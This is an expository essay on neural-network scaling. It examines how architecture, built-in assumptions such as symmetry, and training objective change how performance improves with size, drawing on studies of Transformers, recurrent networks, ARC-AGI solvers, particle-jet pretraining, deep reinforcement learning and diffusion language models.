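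**Scaling the learning rate.** Adam, the usual optimiser for Transformers, moves every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, whether its gradient is large or small. A unit with m inputs has m weights, and their changes in a step tend to reinforce one another, so the unit's output shifts by about m times the learning rate. With a rate of 0.0001, the shift is about 0.1 for a unit with 1,000 inputs and 1 for a unit with 10,000. A learning rate that suits a narrow network is therefore too large for a wide one. Making the learning rate of these layers proportional to 1/m corrects this.

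Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues worked out a full set of such rules in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). They tuned a network of 40 million parameters, transferred its settings to one of 6.7 billion, and beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large network. Without such rules, a developer must either search for new settings at each size or risk mistaking a badly tuned large network for evidence that size has stopped helping.

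The three repairs let a network use whatever size it has without building in any knowledge about photographs or language, which is the kind of design that the best-known argument for scaling supports. Critics who credit design for the success of scaling can also cite these repairs. Deep networks in reinforcement learning later needed much the same ones.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, made that argument from four premises in a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*.

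1. The amount of compute that a given sum of money buys keeps growing exponentially.
2. Researchers tend to plan as if compute were fixed, and on that timescale it does help to build in their own knowledge of a problem.
3. Over a longer period, built-in knowledge stops producing improvements, and it complicates a system in ways that make extra compute harder to use.
4. Search and learning are general methods that go on improving as compute grows.

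Sutton concludes from the history of AI that general methods eventually outperform those built on human knowledge. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same happened in Go two decades later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones.

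The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which generalises from a few fields, all of them with plentiful data or a perfect simulator. Cheaper computing lets a chess program play more games, but it does not give more scans to a hospital that has only 500 of a rare tumour.

Sutton's essay is also about compute rather than parameters. A chess program that searches twice as many positions uses twice the compute with no extra weights. Sutton acknowledges, too, that the winning vision networks kept convolution, which is a built-in assumption about images. The essay therefore supports removing assumptions that extra compute would make unnecessary, but it gives no reason to expect that enlarging an arbitrary network will work as well as redesigning it.

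### Why a learner needs some assumption

The argument for inductive biases starts from the fact that any finite set of examples fits many different rules. The examples alone cannot say which rule holds for new cases, so a learner that predicts anything must favour some rules over others. If its preference suits the problem, it needs fewer examples to find a good rule. Examples and compute are always limited, so a suitable bias can replace some of both. (People who make this argument often add that brains start life with inherited structure.)

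David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem of 1996 formalizes the need for a bias. Suppose three switches control a lamp in some unknown way. The switches have eight possible settings, and we know whether the lamp is on for six of them. For the other two, the lamp could be on-on, on-off, off-on or off-off. If all four are equally likely, every method of prediction gets one of the two right on average, so a huge neural network does no better than a coin toss. The theorem extends this to any problem. All learners have the same error on cases they have not seen when that error is averaged equally over all possible rules.

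The theorem gives equal weight to every possible rule, but in practice some rules are more likely than others. It therefore does not show that each problem needs its own specially designed learner, as some writers conclude. There are 10^50,000 ways to assign ten classes to the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, and almost all of them are as patternless as the shuffled labels that Zhang and colleagues used. The true labels belong to a tiny, highly regular minority.

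Micah Goldblum, Andrew Gordon Wilson and colleagues argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) that real problems mostly have short descriptions and that neural networks are biased towards simple solutions. In their experiments, networks designed for images could compress data from unrelated fields, and even untrained language models assigned higher probability to simple sequences. If they are right, one broad bias towards simplicity may work for many problems, although the theorem still implies that a learner needs some bias.

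The practical disagreement is therefore about how specific the assumptions should be, which depends on the amount of data. Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested this in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) by cutting pictures into patches and feeding them to a Transformer, which has much weaker assumptions about images than a convolutional network. With ImageNet's 1.3 million training images, the Transformer was a few percentage points less accurate than residual convolutional networks of similar size. With up to 300 million images, it was more accurate than they were.

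With enough data, image networks can do without the built-in assumptions of convolution, but those assumptions do not make them worse. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion images, with compute budgets similar to those of the best vision Transformers, and got equally good results on ImageNet.

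### Constants and exponents

Whether a better design keeps its advantage as networks grow depends on which part of the scaling law it changes. The reducible loss, which is the loss above the floor that no network can get below, can be written as A/N^α, where N is the network's size. A better design may lower the constant A, which cuts the reducible loss by the same percentage at every size, or it may raise the exponent α, which makes its advantage grow with N.

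Suppose design P has a reducible loss of 2N^−0.10 and design Q has one of 4N^−0.15. The two losses are equal when N^0.05 = 2, which gives N = 2²⁰, or about one million parameters.

| Parameters | Loss of P | Loss of Q | Size at which P would match Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 0.80 | 1.00 | about 1 thousand |
| 1 million | 0.50 | 0.50 | about 1 million |
| 1 billion | 0.25 | 0.18 | 31 billion |
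| 1 trillion | 0.13 | 0.06 | about 980 trillion |

P performs better than the other design at 10,000 parameters but worse at a billion. An experiment at one small size can therefore lead researchers to pick the wrong design, so they have to test both at several sizes to see how quickly each improves.

A change in the constant alone can still make a large difference. If two designs have an exponent of 0.10 and one has half the constant of the other, the worse design needs 2^(1/0.10) = 1,024 times as many parameters to catch up. The factor is this large because adding parameters helps less when the exponent is small. With Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34, halving the constant is equivalent to only about an eightfold increase in size.

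Early evidence suggested that design mostly changes the constant. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu measured how error falls with more training data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech. Better models lowered the error but did not appear to change the exponent. One explanation of scaling laws predicts this. If the exponent comes from how rare the patterns in the data are, a better design can only reduce the number of weights needed to store each pattern. Halving that number would then have the same effect as doubling N, at any size.

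That prediction assumes that every design has to learn the same patterns. Some designs do not need to learn certain patterns, and others cannot represent them.

### Ten architectures on the same text

Yi Tay and colleagues compared ten architectures in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), using networks of 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The ten included the ordinary Transformer, several modifications of it, and designs that used convolutions or simpler layers in place of attention, the mechanism through which each token draws information from the others. They trained all the networks on the same web text, then trained them further on language tasks and scored them.

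The best design changed with size, and some variants that beat the ordinary Transformer when small did worse than it when large. The ordinary Transformer was rarely the best at a given size, but it improved most consistently as it grew. The Performer, which approximates attention to save compute, scaled badly. Going from the "base" to the "large" size reduced its loss on the training text by 2.7%, compared with 8.4% for the ordinary Transformer.

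The designs are from around 2017 to 2021, so the ranking is out of date. The finding that rankings change with size is still useful, and it is evidence against the idea that adding parameters helps every reasonable architecture about equally. A possible objection is that Tay and colleagues did not tune every design separately at every size, and poor tuning can distort a slope, as it did for Kaplan's small networks.

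### Transformers and recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes text one token at a time and has a memory of fixed size. A Transformer stores a record of every earlier token and uses the whole record to process each new one, so its work per token grows as the text gets longer. Kaplan and colleagues compared Transformers with LSTMs, the leading recurrent design at the time. The two predicted the first tokens of a passage equally well, but the LSTM stopped benefiting from more context after fewer than 100 tokens, while the Transformer kept improving. The LSTM's design limited which patterns it could use, and adding parameters did not close the gap.

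Newer recurrent designs have removed much of this weakness. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), Roger Waleffe and colleagues at NVIDIA trained 8-billion-parameter networks on up to 3.5 trillion tokens, using the same data and settings. The purely recurrent networks, called Mamba, matched or beat the Transformer on many tasks but fell behind when they had to copy from earlier text, such as finding a number in a long telephone list. A hybrid with attention in 7% of its layers beat the Transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by an average of 2.65 percentage points.

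In *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), Maximilian Beck and colleagues trained Transformers and a modernised LSTM with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. The modernised LSTM reached a lower loss for the same compute, and its advantage grew with longer texts. The group had developed that design itself, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

The gain can also be modest. In *Kimi Linear* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot replaced attention with a recurrent mechanism in three of every four layers. In its scaling experiments, this hybrid used training compute about 1.16 times as efficiently as a model with attention in every layer, and it also needed much less memory for long texts. Differences in training efficiency among well-tuned modern language designs therefore look more like differences in the scaling law's constant than in its exponent.

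### Building in a symmetry

If a molecule rotates by 90 degrees, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. An equivariant network has this rule built into its arithmetic, so rotating the input always rotates the output to match. An ordinary network has to learn the rule from examples, usually randomly rotated copies of the training data. Symmetry is a good test of the bitter lesson because it is a built-in assumption that training cannot override and that is exactly true.

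*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer et al., 2024) compared equivariant and ordinary Transformers trained to predict how simulated rigid objects move and collide, varying network size, training length and the amount of data. With few examples, the equivariant networks were clearly better. Ordinary networks closed this gap if they trained for enough passes on randomly rotated copies of the examples, but for any given compute budget the equivariant networks had lower error. For both architectures, loss followed a power law in compute. The best way to divide compute between size and training length differed, so a rule that suits one architecture may not suit the other.

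Khang Ngo and Siamak Ravanbakhsh found a stronger effect in *Scaling laws and symmetry, evidence from neural force fields* (2025). They trained several kinds of network to predict the energy of groups of atoms and the forces on them. The exponents differed between architectures. Equivariant networks improved faster with scale than ordinary ones, and equivariant networks with richer geometric representations improved faster still. The built-in knowledge became more valuable as the networks grew, which is the reverse of what one would expect from a simple reading of Sutton.

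In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Graph Priors* (2025), however, Tobias Kreiman and colleagues trained an unmodified Transformer on the raw coordinates of atoms, with no built-in symmetry and no list of which atoms are neighbours. With the same training compute, its errors were competitive with those of a leading equivariant network. It also learned to pay less attention to distant atoms. Hardware is part of the explanation. Current chips run ordinary Transformers very efficiently but are slow at equivariant arithmetic, so an equivariant network may complete fewer operations in an hour even if it makes better use of each one.

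These results do not necessarily contradict each other, since a network can be competitive at the sizes tested and still improve more slowly as it grows. Together they suggest that building in an exact symmetry at least does not hurt large networks. The built-in knowledge in Sutton's examples was mostly approximate, such as rules of thumb about good chess positions, and an approximate rule eventually limits a learner that has enough data to improve on it.

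### Seven million parameters against hundreds of billions

ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles on coloured grids that François Chollet designed to be easy for people and hard for machines. Each puzzle has a few worked examples of a hidden rule, such as "fill the enclosed shapes", and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder second version.

The Tiny Recursive Model, a network with two layers and 7 million parameters, solved 44.6% of the tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% of those in ARC-AGI-2 (Jolicoeur-Martineau, *Less is More*, 2025). DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters, solved 15.8% and 1.3%. *Less is More* won first place among the papers entered in the 2025 ARC Prize, according to the competition's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

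The network makes up for its small size by reusing the same weights. It holds the question, a draft answer and a block of working notes. It updates the notes six times, then uses them to revise the answer. It goes through this cycle three times, which amounts to 42 layers of computation, and repeats the whole procedure up to 16 times, for up to 672 layers in all. During training, it gets a correction after each run of the whole procedure.

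A two-layer recursive network trained on 1,000 very hard Sudoku puzzles solved 87.4% of 423,000 test puzzles. A four-layer version with twice the parameters and about the same computation solved 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes the larger network's lower score to overfitting, though she says she has no theory of why recursion helps so much.

Her other comparisons show that a built-in assumption can help on one task and hurt on others. On Sudoku, replacing attention with a layer that has a fixed weight for each pair of squares raised accuracy from 74.7% to 87.4%. That layer suits a small grid that never changes size. The same replacement lowered accuracy from 85.3% to zero on large mazes and from 44.6% to 29.6% on ARC-AGI-1, even though on those tasks it increased the network from 7 million parameters to 19 million.

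The comparison with language models is uneven because the Tiny Recursive Model trains specifically on these puzzles, including the worked examples from the test puzzles, and learns a separate identifying code for each one. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, examined a released copy that scored 40%. It scored zero when given a blank or wrong code. The 40% also depended on running 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, with colours swapped or grids turned, and taking the most common answer. A single attempt scored 29.25%. The copy reached 38.25% after its first recursive step, so further steps added little at test time. Recursion may still matter during training, but much of the performance came from training on the task and from voting.

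Grok-4, which Jolicoeur-Martineau lists at 1.7 trillion parameters, had already scored higher than the small network, with 66.7% on the first set and 16.0% on the second. General models have since scored much higher. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first set and 90.4% on the second in July 2026. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8% on the second, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

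Small specialised networks have improved too. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-parameter Transformer redesigned to preserve the two-dimensional layout of the grids. Training it from scratch and producing its answers took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that a 76-million-parameter network, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

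| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | not published | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Tiny Recursive Model (2025) | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Grok-4 (2025) | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| Cognizant's network (2026) | 75 million | about 76% | about 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | not published | 97.5% | 90.4% |

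The scores come from different sets of puzzles with different rules on attempts, so small gaps mean little. The large gaps fit Sutton's pattern well, since a specialised design led many larger general systems for a while before general systems overtook it. But they are weak evidence about parameter count, because the developers of the newest models also changed the training data, the objective and the amount of computation per answer. An entry in the 2026 competition, by Yi-Chia Chen with the Fields Model Initiative, solved 91.25% of a private ARC-AGI-2 set. It used open-source AI and had no internet access, according to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

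The software around a network can matter as much as the network. ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of the ARC-AGI benchmark, consists of small games whose rules the player must discover. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The same model at the same effort setting scored 98.6% with software that also preserved its internal reasoning from one move to the next.

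## The same network trained on different objectives

The comparisons so far varied a network's size or design but mostly kept the same objective. To test whether size helps regardless of the objective, experimenters have to train the same design on the same data with different objectives, each at several sizes. If it does, performance should rise with size under every objective.

### Seven ways to pretrain on particle jets

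Particle physics is unusually well suited to comparing training objectives. A quark or gluon produced in a collider turns into a narrow spray of particles called a jet. Simulators can produce huge numbers of jets and record what started each one, so objectives that need labels and objectives that don't can use the same data. In *Pre-Training for Simulation-Based Science* (2026), Elsharkawy, Birk and colleagues pretrained a Transformer on 100 million simulated jets of ten types, using three objectives.

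- **Classification.** The network names the type of jet.
- **Generation.** The researchers mix a jet x with random noise ε to get (1 − t)x + tε, where t lies between 0 and 1. The network sees the mixture and predicts ε − x, the direction from the jet to the noise. Following that direction backwards from pure noise produces a new jet. This method is called flow matching.
- **Masked modelling.** The network sees 60% of a jet's particles and predicts the properties of the rest. It uses no labels.

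They also trained on each pair of objectives and on all three together, for seven combinations in all, each at about 100 thousand, 7 million and 51 million parameters. They then fine-tuned every network on 1.2 million labelled jets to pick out the ones from top quarks. The score in the table is the number of ordinary jets tested for each one the network wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to catch 30% of the top-quark jets. Higher is better.

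| Pretraining | 100 thousand | 7 million | 51 million | Fitted gain per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,528 | 2,091 | 1,589 | 67 |
| Generation | 1,434 | 1,200 | 1,520 | 7 |
| Masked modelling | 1,793 | 2,217 | 2,399 | 225 |
| Classification | 2,731 | 2,820 | 3,074 | 114 |
| Generation + masked | 1,647 | 1,679 | 2,063 | 132 |
| Classification + generation | 1,996 | 2,781 | 2,874 | 340 |
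| Classification + masked | 2,006 | 2,820 | 2,832 | 327 |
| All three | 2,028 | 2,505 | 2,792 | 279 |

After pretraining on generation alone, the network's score barely changed with size and never beat that of a network with no pretraining. Masked modelling improved fastest of the single objectives as the network grew, but classification scored higher at every size. A classification network with 100 thousand parameters beat a masked network 500 times larger. Classification had an advantage because top-quark jets are among the ten types, which made its pretraining similar to the final task.

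The slopes are less reliable than the scores because each is fitted to only three points. The combined objectives have steep slopes mostly because the smallest network scored poorly on them, apparently because it is too small to learn several objectives at once. Between 7 and 51 million parameters, classification with masked modelling gained only 12 points, while classification alone gained 254 and masked modelling alone gained 182. Over that range, classification improved faster than masked modelling, although the fitted slopes suggest the reverse.

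Even this may be partly an effect of the optimiser. All the largest networks, and every network that used masked modelling, trained with an optimiser called Ranger, while the others used one called Lion, so the classification networks switched from Lion to Ranger at the size where their improvement speeds up. Elsharkawy and colleagues also tuned the settings separately for each combination, which is fairer than using the same settings for all but means that more than the objective differs between rows. The score is also noisy. Two neighbouring checkpoints from one classification run scored 2,969 and 2,556, so the differences among the best 51-million-parameter networks mean little. Masked modelling had the shallowest slope of the three single objectives when measured by test loss instead.

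The gap between generation and classification is too large for any of this to explain. It also reverses when the task changes. Elsharkawy and colleagues fine-tuned the same networks to generate jets from a different dataset, and compared the generated jets with real examples from it. One measure concerns whether a jet splits into two prongs. At 7 million parameters, the error on this measure was 2.0 without pretraining. It was lower, at 1.1, after pretraining on both classification and generation, and higher, at 3.6, after pretraining on classification alone.

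Enlarging the classification-only network from 7 to 51 million parameters raised this error from 3.6 to 9.1. Some of that increase is due to undertraining, since all sizes got the same number of fine-tuning steps and the researchers' early tests showed that the largest networks would have benefited from more. But the largest networks pretrained on generation reached errors between 1.3 and 1.9 in the same number of steps.

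The amount of labelled data matters too. With 10,000 labelled top-quark jets instead of 1.2 million, the masked-modelling networks scored 539, 484 and 24 in order of increasing size. The score of 24 may reflect a failed fine-tuning more than a trend. Networks trained on both masked modelling and classification avoided this drop, scoring 675, 1,375 and 1,175.

Over a 500-fold range of sizes, with the same architecture and data, larger networks did steadily better on the task when trained on one objective but no better when trained on generation. These networks are small by current standards, and the experiment does not rule out that generation might begin to help at a billion parameters.

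### Depth in contrastive reinforcement learning

A jet dataset doesn't depend on how well the network performs, but in reinforcement learning a network collects its own data by acting. Enlarging the network has historically helped much less in this setting. Networks that control simulated robots from measurements such as joint angles usually have only 2 to 5 layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) found an objective under which far deeper networks worked.

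The robot's task is to reach a goal, such as a place in a maze, without demonstrations or any hints about whether it is getting closer. One network, the critic, learns which situations lead to which. It turns the robot's current state s and action a into one list of numbers and a possible future state g into another, and the score f(s, a, g) is higher the closer the two lists are. Training shows it one future state g⁺ that really followed, together with others taken from unrelated attempts, and minimises

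−ln [ exp f(s, a, g⁺) / Σ exp f(s, a, gⱼ) ]

where the sum runs over all the candidates. This is a contrastive objective: the critic has to pick the true future out of a line-up. With 512 candidates, guessing gives a loss of ln 512, or 6.24 nats. A second network, the actor, learns to choose actions that the critic scores highly for the goal.

Wang and colleagues deepened the actor and critic networks from 4 layers to 64 on ten tasks. The score on each task is the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the robot spends near its goal.

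| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, easy pushing | 308 | 762 | 2.5 |
| Robot arm, hard pushing | 171 | 410 | 2.4 |
| Robot arm, picking from a bin | 38 | 219 | 5.7 |
| Four-legged robot, big maze | 61 | 441 | 7.3 |
| Four-legged robot, hardest maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8 |
| Humanoid, open ground | 12.6 | 649 | 52 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 | 50 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 | 1,051 |

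The remaining two tasks, both mazes for the four-legged robot, improved 25-fold and 63-fold. The largest ratios start from scores close to zero, and even with 64 layers the humanoid spends only 6% of its time near the goal in the big maze. The improvement on open ground is much more convincing. The humanoid's behaviour also changed as its score improved. With 4 layers it fell or threw itself towards the goal, with 16 it walked, and with 256 it learned to vault over a maze wall. Performance often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising smoothly.

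Adding width helped much less than adding depth. On three tasks, a network with 8 layers of 256 units beat every 4-layer network, including one with 2,048 units per layer. A layer with m inputs and m outputs has about m² weights, so the 8-layer network has roughly half a million and the wide one roughly 17 million. Parameter count therefore cannot explain the gains. Depth adds more steps of computation in sequence, but it also makes training slower. Training the humanoid on open ground took 11 hours with 64 layers and an hour and a half with 4.

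A deeper network also explores better and so gathers better data, which makes it hard to tell what the extra layers contribute directly. Wang and colleagues separated the two effects by training three networks at once. One controlled the robot and stored its experience, while the other two, one deep and one shallow, trained only on that stored experience. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one from the same data when the controlling network was deep, but both did about equally badly when it was shallow. Extra depth therefore helped only when the data covered enough of the maze.

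This may also be why the method mostly failed on fixed datasets, where the robot cannot explore. With the same objective and architecture as before, going from 4 layers to 64 drastically lowered performance in two of three such tests and slightly raised it in the third.

### What happened to the competing algorithms

Wang and colleagues also deepened the networks in several standard algorithms on the same tasks. SAC and TD3, which learn to predict future reward, gained nothing beyond 4 layers and sometimes got worse. Two algorithms related to imitation learning also gained little, though one of them improved with depth on the easy pushing task. Wang and colleagues concluded that the contrastive objective is essential.

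This is good evidence against the claim that size helps under any objective, though the 64-layer contrastive network did not outperform ordinary SAC in two of the humanoid mazes, so scaling better with depth did not always make an objective the better choice. An algorithm that doesn't benefit from more depth may also still benefit from more width, and earlier studies had already found that algorithms like SAC improve mainly with width.

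The gains with the contrastive objective also depended on the architecture. They required residual connections, normalisation and a smooth activation function (the rule that calculates a unit's output from its input). Performance was significantly worse without normalisation. The design changes that had allowed image networks to grow deep were needed here too, but they did not make every objective benefit from a larger network.

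### Why predicting future reward is harder to scale

SAC and TD3 are forms of value-based reinforcement learning. A network Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward after action a in state s, with later rewards counting for slightly less. Nobody knows the true total during training, so the algorithm builds a target from the reward it just received and the network's own estimate for the next state:

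target = r + γQ̄(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, γ is a discount such as 0.99, and Q̄ is a slightly older copy of the network. If the reward is 1 and the older copy predicts 50 for the next state, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5. If the current network predicts 40, its squared error is about 110.

The estimate of 50 may be badly wrong. An overestimate of 10 in one state adds 9.9 to the target for the state before it, and the error continues backwards. The algorithm also favors actions with high estimates, so it tends to select overestimates. When the older copy is updated, all the targets change. Language model training doesn't have this problem, because the next word in a document doesn't depend on what the network predicted. Extra capacity lets a network fit its targets more closely, which is useful only if the targets are good, and simply enlarging value networks has often made training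 diverge.

Jesse Farebrother and colleagues changed the form of the loss in *Stop Regressing* (2024). They divided the range of possible values into bins and had the network output a probability for each bin instead of a single number. If the bins are ten points wide, a target of 50.5 becomes a small bell curve, with most of its weight shared about equally between the bins for 40–50 and 50–60. The network then trains with the same cross-entropy loss as a language model. One likely advantage is that very inaccurate targets disrupt training less. With squared error, the correction grows in proportion to the error, so a target that is wrong by 1,000 produces a correction a hundred times larger than one that is wrong by 10. With bins, the correction to each output has a fixed limit.

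Farebrother and colleagues found that enlarging an ordinary network trained with squared error lowered its score on Atari games. An architecture that divides the work among several "expert" subnetworks removed this decline. With that architecture, networks trained with a classification loss scaled similarly to those trained with squared error but scored about 30% higher. When networks learned many variants of two games together, those trained with classification also improved more reliably with size than those trained with squared error.

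Later networks improve with size even though their targets still change during training. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) studied BRO and SimbaV2, two descendants of SAC. Both use residual networks with strong regularisation, meaning constraints that keep training from distorting the weights. SimbaV2, for example, rescales its weights to a fixed length after every update. Fu and colleagues varied the width from 256 to 4,096 units on simulated robot tasks and found that wider networks had lower error on experience held out from training.

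Averaging more examples for each update (a larger batch) makes the update more accurate, and this always lowered the training error. In the small networks, however, it often raised the held-out error. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the small networks' limited capacity, which means that correcting the estimate for one situation also changes the estimates for others. Those changed estimates then become targets, and when they are wrong, more accurate updates towards them spread the errors more efficiently.

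The explanation was tested with a spectator network, which learned to reproduce the main network's targets but had no influence on them. When the main network was 512 units wide, even a spectator of 2,048 units had a high held-out error. When the main network was 2,048 units wide, spectators of 512 or 1,024 units could match its targets well. The larger network's targets were evidently easier to generalise from.

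For these designs, size even follows a formula much like Chinchilla's. The amount of experience D needed to reach a given score was

D = D_min + (a/σ)^α + (b/N)^β

where N is the network's size, σ is the number of updates per new piece of experience, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The average error of the formula was 10% on the combinations used to fit it and 18% on combinations beyond their range. Fu and colleagues then compared ways of spending the same extra compute. Enlarging the network alone required 11% more experience than the best mixture of N and σ, and increasing the updates alone required 26% more.

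Fu and colleagues varied only width, because it had helped value-based methods more than depth. Wang and colleagues found that depth helped more than width for the contrastive objective. A developer who knows only that larger networks do better would therefore not know whether to add width or depth.

### Pictures with and without captions

In computer vision, making a network larger helps under most popular objectives, but the gains stop at a smaller size under some than under others. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (David Fan, Shengbang Tong and colleagues, 2025) compared two objectives on the same images. One was that of CLIP, a long-popular contrastive method that learns to match each picture with its own caption among many others. The other was that of a self-supervised method that ignores captions. It shows two networks different crops of one picture and trains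 one network to match the other's output.

CLIP networks, which learn from images with captions, had usually been better at answering questions about pictures than self-supervised networks, which learn from images alone. The advantage could have come from the language, as many people thought, or from the images, because the two kinds had been trained on different ones. Fan and colleagues trained both kinds on the same 2 billion web images, with networks of 1 to 7 billion parameters, then connected each network to a language model and tested it on sixteen sets of questions. The CLIP networks levelled off at around 3 billion parameters, while the self-supervised networks, which were behind at the smaller sizes, kept improving up to 7 billion and caught up.

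A test at 1 billion parameters would therefore have favoured captions. Training on captions levelled off early, plausibly because a caption mentions only a few of the things in a picture, so a network can match the caption to the picture without learning about the rest. The result applies to one caption-based method and one collection of captions, and richer captions might well raise the size at which improvement levels off.

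### Next-token prediction and diffusion on scarce text

Language models can also be trained with masked diffusion instead of next-token prediction. During training, the model receives passages with a random fraction of the tokens hidden and predicts them from the visible tokens before and after them. To generate text, it starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several steps. When each piece of text is used only once in training, masked diffusion also scales as a power law, but it needs up to 16 times as much compute as next-token prediction to reach the same loss.

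Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, compared next-token prediction with diffusion when text is scarce but compute is not. They trained 100 networks with each objective, with 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters, on at most 100 million distinct tokens. The Transformer was the same apart from which tokens it could attend to. With 100 million tokens, next-token prediction reached its best held-out loss, 3.71 nats, after 50 passes over the data and then overfitted. Diffusion was still improving at 500 passes and reached 3.55.

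The compute needed for diffusion to overtake next-token prediction grew as the 2.17th power of the amount of text, so ten times the text requires about 150 times the compute. Even if this result is taken at face value, diffusion has an advantage only in fields where data are very scarce relative to the available compute.

Much of that advantage has since disappeared. Those networks all used the usual, weak weight decay, and Lovelace and colleagues have shown how much stronger weight decay reduces overfitting. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with both weak and strong weight decay. These are the held-out losses of networks with 257 million parameters after training on 100 million distinct tokens.

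| Objective | Weak weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

The figures for diffusion are upper limits on its true loss, so 3.48 is not necessarily worse than 3.42. Losses were also similar at 140 million and 664 million parameters. The comparison slightly favours next-token prediction, because Xu and colleagues tuned its settings thoroughly but gave diffusion the same weight decay without further tuning. Even so, a setting unrelated to the objective changed the loss more than the objective did.

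Researchers still disagree about why diffusion resists overfitting. Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute it to the many different orders in which diffusion models learn to predict tokens. When they trained ordinary networks on 16 orderings of each passage, the loss came close to diffusion's, but hiding some input tokens instead did not help. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes the resistance to hiding tokens, and reports that next-token prediction can do as well or better with suitable regularisation.

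Xu and colleagues' experiments partly support the second explanation. They kept next-token prediction but added a second loss, for predicting the next token when some of the earlier ones are hidden. On top of strong weight decay, this lowered the loss by 0.006 nats at 72 million parameters and by 0.03 at 1.4 billion. The largest networks benefit most because they have the most spare capacity for memorising. The gain is modest, equivalent to training on about 1.3 times as much text, and the method requires extra compute.

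### Does next-token prediction scale because it rewards everything?

Most of the evidence for scaling laws comes from next-token prediction, and there is an appealing explanation of why that objective scales so well. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of the whole text, so learning any regularity in the text, however rare, lowers the network's loss. The network can lower its held-out loss only by predicting the next token better. Feedback is also plentiful, since a single token can carry up to 15.6 bits with a vocabulary of 50,257.

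Other objectives require a network to learn less. A jet's label carries at most 3.3 bits, however many particles the jet contains. A contrastive objective with 512 candidates can reward a network for at most 9 bits per example, and once the network reliably picks the right candidate, learning more no longer improves its score. The network may also pick the right candidate using an irrelevant clue. For example, if every video in a collection has its own lighting, it can match two frames of the same video by brightness alone. If this explanation is right, making a network larger should stop helping sooner with these objectives.

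The levelling-off of CLIP fits this explanation well, but the jet experiments do not. Flow matching also has to learn the whole distribution of the data, yet pretraining with it was useless for recognising top quarks, while pretraining on the 3.3-bit label worked best. An objective that rewards learning all the structure in the data also rewards learning much that a given task doesn't need, and a network of limited size may use its capacity on that. Web text contains many of the tasks people care about, from translation to arithmetic, so next-token prediction on it partly avoids this problem, thanks to the data as much as the objective.

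The self-supervised image networks are another awkward case. Training a network to produce similar outputs for two crops of the same picture encourages it to discard whatever the crops don't share, yet networks trained this way still improved with size, up to 7 billion parameters.

Contrastive reinforcement learning is even harder to explain this way, since its objective has a low ceiling and is open to shortcuts, yet making the network sixteen times deeper brought enormous gains. Results from a U-shaped maze suggest why. The 4-layer critic appeared to rate how promising a state was by its straight-line distance from the goal, even with a wall in between, while the 64-layer critic had learned the layout of the maze. Straight-line distance is a shortcut that works fairly well, but it ranks some future states wrongly, so a network able to learn more could still do better on the objective.

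The explanation could still hold if the gains stop at some larger size, because these networks are tiny. At 256 units per layer, a 64-layer network has about 4 million weights and a 1,024-layer one about 67 million. Only larger experiments can settle this. But defending the explanation this way means accepting that an objective can benefit from size without rewarding every bit of structure. The evidence better fits a weaker version, in which size helps for as long as lowering the loss further requires learning something the task needs. How long that lasts depends on the data as well as the objective, as the same contrastive method's failure on fixed datasets shows.

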